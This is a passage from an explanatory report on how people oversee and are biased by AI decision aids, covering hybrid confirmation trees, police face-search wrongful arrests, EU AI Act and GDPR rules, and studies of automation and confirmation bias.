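The two problems have separate measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher shares become positive and lower shares become negative. A larger d′ means she is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A positive c means she tends to reject advice, and a negative c means she tends to accept it.

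For people with advice, the average rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong tendency to reject the advice. If each match with the program counts as an acceptance, the tie-breakers have a d′ of about 0.48, which is hardly better, but a c of about −0.31, which means they tended to accept. On these averages, most of the tree's advantage comes from tie-breakers siding with the program more often, and very little from their being better at spotting its errors.

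This would mean some organisations could get much of the benefit by persuading the first person to take more advice, without adding a second. The hotel review results support this. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones (51% correct), while the program was right 87% of the time. When people saw the program's answer and a statement of its accuracy, they did 6 percentage points better than the tree.

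Being more willing to accept advice would not help everywhere. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time, the program was right 84% of the time, and people already accepted about the right amount of advice. To match the tree, they would have needed to get much better at recognising when the program was wrong. Explanations are supposed to help with this, but they did not do so consistently in the four datasets that included them. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about the same in two and worse in three.

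Berger and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. But they calculated H and F from the same data they used to test the model, so it is more useful for diagnosing a clinic's existing arrangement than for forecasting how a new one would perform.

### Would the tree work in a real clinic?

Nobody in the ten datasets worked in a tree. The researchers recombined answers from people who thought they were judging alone, and no tie-breaker knew anyone had disagreed. A real tie-breaker would know the case was contentious, which might make her more careful. She might also learn which answer came from the program or from a senior colleague, and then anchoring could return. First judges might take less care if they knew someone else would settle the difficult cases. In the British breast-screening study in which people did arbitrate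 between human readers and a program, the arbitrators wrongly overruled the program on some cancers.

The comparison also has weaknesses in its data on advice. In some of the original experiments people judged first, and in others they saw the program's answer at once, so the pooled result cannot show which order the tree improves on. Four of the ten datasets did not record the same person's opinion both before and after advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated adoption of the advice by comparing groups. They counted adoption as zero when the calculation gave an impossible value or when everyone in the group without advice had already agreed with the program. These zeros probably make the estimate of how often people took advice too low.

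The tree also uses more people than the advisory arrangement it outperformed. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of people, for example by asking a second person to review any case where the first rejected the program's advice. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the 4.45 points comes from independence and how much from the extra person.

That extra person's ability matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues ranked them by their accuracy without it. Pairing people with a high-performing tie-breaker raised accuracy more than giving them advice did, by 17 points for the weakest third and 5.6 points for the strongest. With a low-performing tie-breaker, the tree was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice. A clinic would therefore want its less experienced clinicians to judge first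 and its best ones to break ties, which would also take up less of the experts' time.

Even then, the tree might be a poor choice for some decisions because it lets more of the program's errors through. When the program was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. By the rough count above, the tree loses its advantage over advice if accepting one of the program's errors does about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting one of its correct answers. Which error does more harm depends on the task. The tree identified a larger share of positive cases, such as cancers or deepfakes, in all ten datasets, but a larger share of negative cases in only five.

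It also fails when people's judgement is close to guessing. Under the formula, the tree is more accurate than the program alone only if

pₐ / (1 − pₐ) < (pₕ / (1 − pₕ))².

The square appears because it takes two people to overrule the program. If people are right 70% of the time, the tree improves on any program that is less than about 84% accurate. If they are right 51% of the time, as they were with the hotel reviews, it improves only on programs that are less than about 52% accurate. With the 87% accurate program from that study, the tree would be only about 70% accurate, because people's tie-breaks would be little better than chance.

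## What changes when the operator is not the decision-maker?

Whether a second person makes a decision safer depends mostly on what information they receive. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the second person judges the whole case and never learns the program's answer. Many organisations with a separate decision-maker instead give that person the program's answer but little of the case. For example, a radiographer runs the pneumonia program and tells the clinician "it's positive", or a police analyst runs a face search and sends a detective one name.

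### What a second person adds, and what she never sees

A clinician who runs the program herself sees everything it produces, including how close the score was to the threshold and whether a second run gave a different result. But she also chooses the input and can stop as soon as she gets the result she expected. This one-person arrangement is now common outside medicine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that *AI agents*, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, ask their users for approval as they work. The person who wants the task finished therefore also oversees it.

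A separate decision-maker can bring a fresh judgement because she did not choose the input, has put no effort into the search, and may know something about the patient that the operator doesn't. But she adds this judgement only if she looks at the evidence herself, not just the operator's summary of it.

The operator's summary often leaves out the program's uncertainty. Suppose the program gives 100 patients a pneumonia score of 0.95 and another 100 a score of 0.55, both scores are well calibrated, and the radiographer reports all 200 as positive. The clinician knows only that 75% of the people in this group have pneumonia. If she treats anyone whose probability is above 70% without further tests, she treats all 200. That includes 45 healthy people from the second group, whom she would have tested first if she had seen their scores.

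The clinician may also never learn of results that the operator discards, as when a radiographer runs the program on five crops of an image and passes on only the highest score. If each run has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the runs err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in five runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Crops of the same image would tend to err together, so the true chance would be lower, but still above the 10% that the clinician assumes.

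The operator's doubts are the hardest thing to pass on to the decision-maker. A radiographer may have noticed that the patient moved, but a form with only "positive" and "negative" boxes has nowhere to record this.

Information theory has a general rule for such chains, the data processing inequality. If T is the truth, Y the program's output and R a report that depends only on Y, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; Y),

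where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The report can never reveal more about the patient than the output did. An operator can improve on the output only by adding evidence of her own, such as the fact that the patient moved.

### A police face search, step by step

Police face searches have more links than this, and the people involved often work for different organisations. A typical search goes as follows:

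1. **The image.** An investigator takes a picture of the offender, usually a still from a security camera. If it is blurred or taken from above, every later step inherits the fault.
2. **The candidate list.** The program compares the image with a database and ranks the faces that resemble it most. As with fingerprints, a larger database contains closer lookalikes.
3. **The analyst's choice.** An analyst compares the candidates with the image, rejects most of them and passes one on as a lead.
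4. **The investigator's case.** A detective looks into that person and may ask a judge for an arrest warrant.
5. **The line-up.** A witness looks at the suspect's photograph among photographs of other people and says whether one of them is the offender.

The analyst at the third step may know that the second candidate matched almost as well as the first, but the detective receives only one name. The judge who signs the warrant knows only what the detective wrote in the application. Each can also assume that someone else has checked the identification or will check it.

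The distance between operator and decision-maker can be large. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a face-search system called FACES. At its peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could use it to search tens of millions of police photographs and driver's licence pictures, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

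### Why the witness may add very little

The program picked the suspect for his resemblance to the offender, and the witness at the line-up also goes by resemblance. If the suspect is innocent, the feature that led the program to pick him may well lead the witness to pick him too. The two identifications then fail the condition for independence, even if nobody tells the witness anything. A detective may still see the line-up as an independent test, because the witness has never heard of the program.

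The value of a witness's choice depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose they pick guilty suspects 60% of the time. They might pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time if police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a phone call to the victim, but 40% of the time if a face search found him. The choice would then multiply the odds of guilt by 12 (60/5) in the first case and by 1.5 (60/40) in the second.

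Now suppose the search returned four faces that the analyst could hardly tell apart, and one of them is the offender's. The man she passed on to the detective has a 25% chance of being guilty. If a witness then picks him, and the detective treats this as ordinary witness evidence, the detective will put the chance at 80%. The correct figure is 33%, so the man is still probably innocent. The percentages are invented, but this mistake does lead detectives to overestimate the chance of guilt, and the overestimate grows with the size of the database.

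A shop employee who knows the offender only from the security video provides even less independent evidence, almost none, because the employee is comparing the suspect with the same footage the program used.

The police could fill the line-up with people they know to be innocent who resemble the video image as closely as the suspect does. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but the witness would also find it harder to recognise a guilty one. Evidence unrelated to faces is a better check. For example, a record of the suspect's bank card being used 1,000 miles away at the time of the crime is equally informative whether or not the suspect looks like the offender.

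### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. A face search led police to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint that July, and she spent more than five months in jail.

The operator and the decision-maker belonged to different police forces. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* reports that West Fargo's police held the licence for Clearview AI's program and had received "numerous requests" from Fargo's police to use it. A Fargo detective sought the warrant.

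Lipps sued the detective and the city of Fargo in September 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays reporting by Fox News, gives her account. Police searched with the photograph on a fake identification card rather than a still from the bank's cameras. If the card showed someone other than the thief, even a perfect match would have found the wrong woman. West Fargo police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo police allegedly presented the same match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had independently verified it. Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage did not have.

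These details are allegations, but prosecutors dismissed all the charges in December 2025, and Fargo's police and city government acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026. If the complaint is right about West Fargo, the program's mistake alone cannot explain the arrest, because West Fargo's police saw the match and stopped there. Their doubts were more useful than the match itself, and the warrant application needed above all to include them.

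Robert Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, alleges that a search result similarly changed meaning between steps. FACES listed him among the possible matches for a man who had approached a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, the investigating officer treated the list as "a near-certain identification" and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was believed to be a regular customer. He is suing the city and officers from three agencies.

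Courts have begun to say what a decision-maker must add to an AI program's conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have qualified immunity, which can protect officials from being sued. The ruling settles the rule but does not establish what the detective did, because at this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's claims as true.

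According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already treated face matches only as leads. Lipps's complaint mentions similar policies in North Dakota. A rule against relying on a match alone evidently does little if nobody checks the warrant application for other evidence.

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. The true number may be higher, since a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes avoid recording their use of AI. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police run.

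### How much of the decision was the person's?

The detective in a case like these had the authority to decide, but he may have contributed very little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate a person's role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation has given her, from her causal responsibility, meaning what she actually contributed. They measure causal responsibility for yes-or-no decisions as

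responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's choice and Y is the program's answer. H(X) is the entropy of her choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. H(X|Y) is how unpredictable they remain to someone who already knows what the program answered. The result is 1 if the program's answer gives no clue to her choice, and 0 if it always gives her choice away.

The table shows some values for a program that gives each answer half the time and a person who departs from both answers equally often.

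| How often her choice matches the program's answer | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer tested predictions from a model of a perfectly rational person in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from programs of differing ability. The predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured shares and with how much they felt they had contributed. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better program. They relied on it too little, so they took on a larger share than they should have.

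Even an ideal overseer will therefore contribute little if the program is much better than she is. Giving her the final say changes her role responsibility but not her contribution.

The measure cannot distinguish influence from agreement, which limits its use for judging independence. Suppose a clinician and a program are each right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and she never sees its output. They will agree in 82% of cases because both are usually right, and the formula will give her a share of 68%, even though the program had no effect on her.

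A large human share is not necessarily a good one. A detective who decided by tossing a coin would have a human share of 100%. Adding people to a chain can also raise the human share without improving the decision. If an analyst follows the program 95% of the time and a detective follows the analyst 95% of the time, each departing at random, the detective raises the human share of the final choice from 29% to 45% by adding only noise.

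### The personal cost of disagreeing

A decision-maker may follow a recommendation that she thinks is wrong, because she would be in more trouble for rejecting it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have caused no problems has a cost of c₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost of c₂. A judge who wants the lowest expected cost should release the defendant if the risk is no higher than

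c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, the threshold is 20%. But when the program has recommended jail, a judge who releases someone and turns out to be wrong also faces a personal cost, Δ, such as an audit or public anger. The threshold becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With a Δ of 4, the threshold for jailing falls to 11%. The judge now jails a defendant whose risk he puts at 15% after weighing the program's recommendation as evidence. His error comes from what he stands to lose. He has not overestimated the risk and need not trust the program, so better information about its accuracy would not correct his decision.

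The model can also produce the opposite error. If the program recommends release and the judge fears blame for jailing someone against its advice, his threshold rises above 20%.

This mathematical argument shows what would happen if judges faced such a penalty, but it doesn't measure whether they do. In the ten datasets from the previous section, people who received advice mostly kept their own answers, but few risked their careers by doing so. Albright's 2023 study of real bail decisions, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, is closer to what the model describes. It found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

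The suggested remedies change the program. It could recommend jail less often when judges find that advice hard to reject, give a neutral "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, or withhold the risk score in borderline cases. Judges would then use what they learned in court without worrying about contradicting a recommendation. An organisation could also directly reduce the incentive to agree with the program by reviewing decisions that follow its advice as well as those that override it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing both. If a hospital investigates only the clinicians who override the program, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice for them, even when it is not safe for their patients.

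Separating the roles can either remove the fear of departing from the program's recommendation or increase it. A second person who judges the case without knowing the recommendation has no such fear. In *Believing or doubting*, an article from the research laboratory of France's data protection regulator, Barot (2024) counts an arrangement like the hybrid confirmation tree among those that best protect a person's own judgement. But if the recommendation is passed up to superiors with the case, anyone who disagrees has to contradict both the program and the colleagues who have already accepted its recommendation.

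### Who takes the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The crumple zone in a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the person is harmed and the system's reputation is protected.

An arrest in Reno, Nevada, shows how this can happen when a match passes through several people. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger in September 2023 as a possible match for a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Casino security stopped him and called the police. Killinger showed a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who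 told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

According to Killinger's complaint, Jager took full responsibility in his sworn testimony in January 2026, saying that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none. But he was a new officer following his sergeant's instruction. He also testified that the department's custom was to accept such matches, and he said he had made possibly hundreds of similar arrests. Court filings by the city suggest that the police considered the casino's software so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify suspects.

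Jager had some power over the outcome, since he was holding the evidence against the match, and following the program anyway is the strong form of automation bias. Elish's phrase does not excuse him, but it draws attention to the people his admission leaves out, such as the sergeant, whoever failed to write a policy, and the casino staff who reported a possible match as certain.

Businesses that use AI agents may put their employees in the same position. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, which leaves a person "formally responsible but practically powerless".

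### Two people under Article 14

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second person for one kind of program, remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this wording as of 27 July 2026.

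The two-person rule has an exception that could cover most police searches. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt, but only where the rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Even then, the rest of Article 14 applies, including the duty to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the text of the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the new rules cover a system already in use on that date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a face-search system before December 2027 could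 therefore have until August 2030 to comply, even if no exception applies to it.

How much independence the rule will produce depends on how "separately" is interpreted. The introduction to the Act, which helps courts interpret it and is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, says that one of the two people may be the system's operator and that automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. It doesn't say whether the second person may know what the first one concluded, so it doesn't rule out two people at adjacent desks looking at the same two photographs and pressing "confirm" one after the other.

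Even two people working separately would compare the same pair of faces, so they would tend to accept the same lookalikes. The law does not require the second person to check something other than the face, but it would add more protection if it did.

### When the score is already the decision

Another EU rule can apply if the operator has in effect already made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores, which banks use when they consider loan applications. SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, and the bank could say that a person made the decision.

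The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. The court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a company could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two.

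The ruling does not make every credit score a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains that national courts must find out in each case whether the score was decisive, and that German courts have reached different answers. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, reports that one court openly departed from earlier rulings in Dresden and refused to make an agency disclose how it weighted its criteria. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, judges at Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October.

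Reed Smith advises companies to be able to show that a score is only one of several factors. That is sensible legal advice, but a list of factors doesn't prove that the bank made an independent judgement. If the bank also considers missed payments that SCHUFA already used to calculate the score, it is counting the same evidence twice. The bank would have a stronger case if its staff looked at something the score leaves out, such as a new job, and sometimes changed the outcome because of it.

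The ruling concerns contracts and the GDPR, so it does not govern police face searches, which fall under a separate EU directive. Its reasoning still fits them well. If detectives nearly always arrest the person the analyst names, the analyst's choice is the real decision, and a check would do the most good there.

### Is required review only a formality?

These rules all assume that a person who reviews an output will exercise judgement. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that governments mistake a person's presence for her judgement. In his experiments, getting direct answers from a program led people to rely on it more over time, and they missed even obvious errors when it later gave wrong advice. Productivity targets make this worse, because a reviewer who questions an output falls behind colleagues who don't, and Spatola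 calls the result "procedural theater".

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* examines the SCHUFA case and rulings by national courts and regulators, including cases about Uber and Deliveroo. It concludes that Article 22's restrictions on automated decisions still apply if a human reviewer merely rubber-stamps the output and has no criteria for interpreting it or no authority to depart from it.

This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A person refused a loan rarely knows whether the reviewer was free to disagree with the program, or how long the reviewer spent on the file. A reviewer with clear criteria and full authority can also still follow the program out of habit, which is the problem Spatola describes.

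How often reviewers overrule the program doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes. If a program is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who overrules it in 2% of cases may be catching every mistake or overruling it at random. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after long use of a program. A bank could do this by planting 50 applications with wrong scores among the ordinary ones over several months. If a reviewer corrected only five of them, her approval of other applications would be weak evidence that their scores were right.

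For a face search, the planted case could be a photograph of a volunteer who is not in the database. The program would still return its closest lookalikes, and any name the analyst passed on would be a mistake. The police would have to stop the test before a detective acted on that name.

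## How does confirmation bias arise between a person and a program?

Confirmation bias, unlike automation bias, depends on an earlier belief. A clinician who already suspects pneumonia may accept a program's high score without the checks she would have given a low one. If she has no opinion, she may form one from the score and then look for signs that support it. The belief may also be a stereotype, as when an official follows a program's warning about a person more readily because of the group that person belongs to.

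### Advice that fits an opinion

Health Education England, which trained staff for England's health service, warns that clinicians may accept a program's output uncritically when it matches their intuition, even if there is evidence that the program is unreliable for that kind of case. It uses a separate term, rejection bias, for dismissing output that contradicts their intuition. A clinician with both habits would keep her initial diagnosis and become more confident in it.

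Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written descriptions of patients. Participants made a diagnosis and received a recommendation from a mock AI system, which they were more inclined to trust and accept when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from theirs. *‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar result for Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them.

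These results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because people can agree with a program without relying on it. To demonstrate confirmation bias, an experiment has to show that people give the program's evidence more weight when it fits their opinion than when it doesn't.

### When the expert and the program make the same mistake

The most harmful case is false confirmation, in which a program confirms a person's mistake by making the same one. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* takes the term from Rosenbacke's 2024 study of doctors who assessed the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis that the program had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

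*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* looked for the same effect in estimates of tumour cells. Its experiment had the same design as the anchoring experiment described earlier, in which experts judged tissue images alone and later with a program's prediction. The two papers probably analyse the same estimates, so they should not count as separate evidence.

For their first test, the researchers selected 216 estimates in which the expert's first answer, the program's prediction and the expert's final answer all erred in the same direction, and the final answer was more than five percentage points out. Apart from a small constant, they found that

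final estimate − prediction = 0.61 × (first estimate − prediction).

(The paper subtracts the last pair in the opposite order, which would make the number negative.) If the prediction was 10 points from the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was typically about 6 points from the prediction; if it was 30 points away, the final gap was about 18. The researchers concluded that experts stay closer to a program that agrees with them, and the link was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

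However, the same equation can be rearranged as

final estimate = 0.61 × first estimate + 0.39 × prediction.

An expert who always gave the prediction 39% of the weight, however close it was to her own estimate, would produce this result without any confirmation bias. The p-value only rules out a slope of zero, the slope expected if experts copied the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed weight could explain the link, so they ran a second test comparing cases in which the prediction was within 15 points of the expert's wrong first estimate with cases in which it was further away.

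| Program's prediction | Number of estimates | Weight of first estimate (standard error) | Weight of prediction (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, and wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| Further away | 139 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

Experts seem to give more weight to predictions close to their own, as you would expect from confirmation bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no test of the difference between the two rows. Judging by the standard errors, the gap of 0.17 between the weights of the predictions has a standard error of about 0.18. The weights in the first row are also hard to estimate, because when the program's prediction is nearly the same as the expert's, a final answer near both reveals little about which one the expert followed.

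Another problem is that the first row includes only cases in which the final answer was still wrong in the same direction. It leaves out estimates from experts who noticed the shared mistake and corrected it, so the study cannot show how often a program's agreement keeps a mistake in place.

Experts were more confident in the first group, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24 in the second. This could matter because a pathologist who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague. But the researchers did not test this difference either, and experts may have felt more confident about some images regardless of what the program predicted.

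They also found that the slope fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one, and took this to mean that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. By the same algebra, the drop could mean that experts raised the weight of every prediction from 0.35 to 0.44. The study also found that experts relied on the program more when they were short of time, which supports this simpler explanation.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also cites research in which people agreed more with a program that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate program that made different ones. If this holds generally, people are more receptive to programs that are less able to correct them because the programs make similar mistakes.

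### Quiz teams with two programs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded people's opinions moments before they saw a program's answer. They ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose from 16 programs. On some questions, the players on a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two programs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% for the first answers to 81.7% for the final ones.

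In the paper, teams kept a wrong first answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%) when one program gave the same wrong answer and the other program's output contained the right one. When neither program supported the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch in only 2.0% of 967 cases, or about 19. About half of all the missed corrections therefore came from just 31 cases.

The effect also depended on how sure the team had been:

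| Team's first answer was wrong, and the team was | One program agreed with it | Neither program agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Kept it in 81.0% of 21 cases | Kept it in 8.3% of 157 cases |
| Unsure | Kept it in 30.0% of 10 cases | Kept it in 0.7% of 810 cases |

Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would the sensible rule of keeping the team's first answer whenever one program agrees with it. In the 31 cases, the team and one program agreed on a wrong answer while the other program had the right one. The paper's figures imply that in at least 183 other cases, the team's first answer was right and exactly one program agreed with it. A team that always followed the rule would therefore have been right in about six out of seven of all these cases. The 64.5% is based only on the 31 cases in which the rule would have failed.

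These counts are approximate. The groups in the paper's table add up to 1,664 decisions, more than the 1,440 it reports elsewhere.

A fairer test would show the same three answers to players who had not yet answered the question. If these players chose the majority answer as often as the original teams kept their own answer, the teams' loyalty to their own opinion would not explain the result.

Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues ran a much smaller study, *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, in which 12 people approved or rejected loans, first alone and then with ChatGPT. They conclude that using the program tends to cause confirmation bias. But participants were right 54% of the time alone and 53% with the program, so the study found no measurable harm to their accuracy.

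### Looking for support after seeing the answer

A person with no opinion can get one from the program. If she reads in its answer that a surgical complication calls for a particular drug, she will probably search for the two together. Most of the pages she finds will mention both, and unless one contradicts the answer, she may feel that she has checked it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, studied this kind of checking. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise programs that know more than they do. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. For each question, participants

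1. stated how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read an answer written by GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and stated the probabilities again;
3. searched online for about 20 minutes without using other AI programs, and gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

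Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants still showed some ability to tell them apart.

A small rise in confidence can be justified even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose a 20-minute search finds an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A person who starts 75% sure of the program's answer should go up to 79% if she finds no contradiction and down to 50% if she does. She would therefore become slightly more confident in 70% of wrong answers. But her average confidence in wrong answers would drop to about 71%, because the falls are larger than the rises.

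If confidence is measured in log-odds, a person who correctly judges how much her searches can reveal will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, whatever kind of search she does. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up, so they must have misjudged what they found.

Confirmation bias is one possible reason. They may also have overestimated how much a beginner can learn about surgery or contract law in 20 minutes, or the web pages may have been misleading. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment cannot show how confident people would have become without it. A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to see the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer to the same question before they searched. If those who saw no answer became just as confident in the wrong answer, seeing the program's answer could not be the cause.

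Recchia and colleagues had set out to test the research questions, not confirmation bias, and their planned comparisons found no significant benefit:

| Measure | With research questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds for the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in those log-odds from start to finish | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

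In the first of two recruitment waves, participants did significantly worse on all three measures with the research questions, while the second wave showed no difference. The questions may have been a poor guide. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done slightly better by always accepting its answer without doing any research. The researchers suspect that deferring to the model also explains some earlier successes of people working with language models. In data from a 2022 experiment, people who exchanged more messages with the program were less often right on factual questions. This would make sense if they answered the questions they could and accepted the program's answers to the rest.

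Showing people arguments for both answers, another possible remedy, had no clear overall advantage in a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people and an older program. The half who saw these arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the program and 75% for the program alone.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official who has no opinion about the person whose file she is reading may still have expectations about that person's group. If a program predicts that a teacher will perform badly, she may accept the prediction at once when the teacher is from a stereotyped minority, but look for other explanations when the teacher is from the majority. Researchers call this selective adherence.

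Two experiments gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment found no evidence of automation bias. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert, so the bias did not depend on using a program.

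The researchers compared the algorithm with a human adviser, so their result on automation bias shows only whether people defer more to machines than to humans. People who followed both equally against the evidence would show no special deference to machines, but they would still have automation bias.

Selective adherence did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefit recipients. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but the effect may instead be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living.

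If selective adherence occurs, testing the program alone will not reveal it. Suppose a program wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 out of every 100 teachers in each of two groups. If officials accept seven of those ten predictions in the first group and four in the second, the first group suffers nearly twice as many wrong decisions, even though the program's error rate is the same for both. *‘Just like I thought’* similarly concludes that police officers who are free to disagree with a program can correct its faults, but that this freedom also limits how far a fair program can correct the officers.

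People can also adopt a program's bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 people in the United States screened job applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the program's racial bias, even when it was moderate. People show automation bias if they follow a program equally readily whether it favours or disadvantages a stereotyped group. They show selective adherence only if they follow it more readily in one case than in the other.

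To detect that difference, an experimenter should therefore change a person's group while keeping the recommendation and the rest of the file the same. Asking officials for their opinion of the case beforehand may not be enough, because the stereotype may have shaped that opinion too, or they may not have formed one yet.

### How to tell confirmation bias from automation bias

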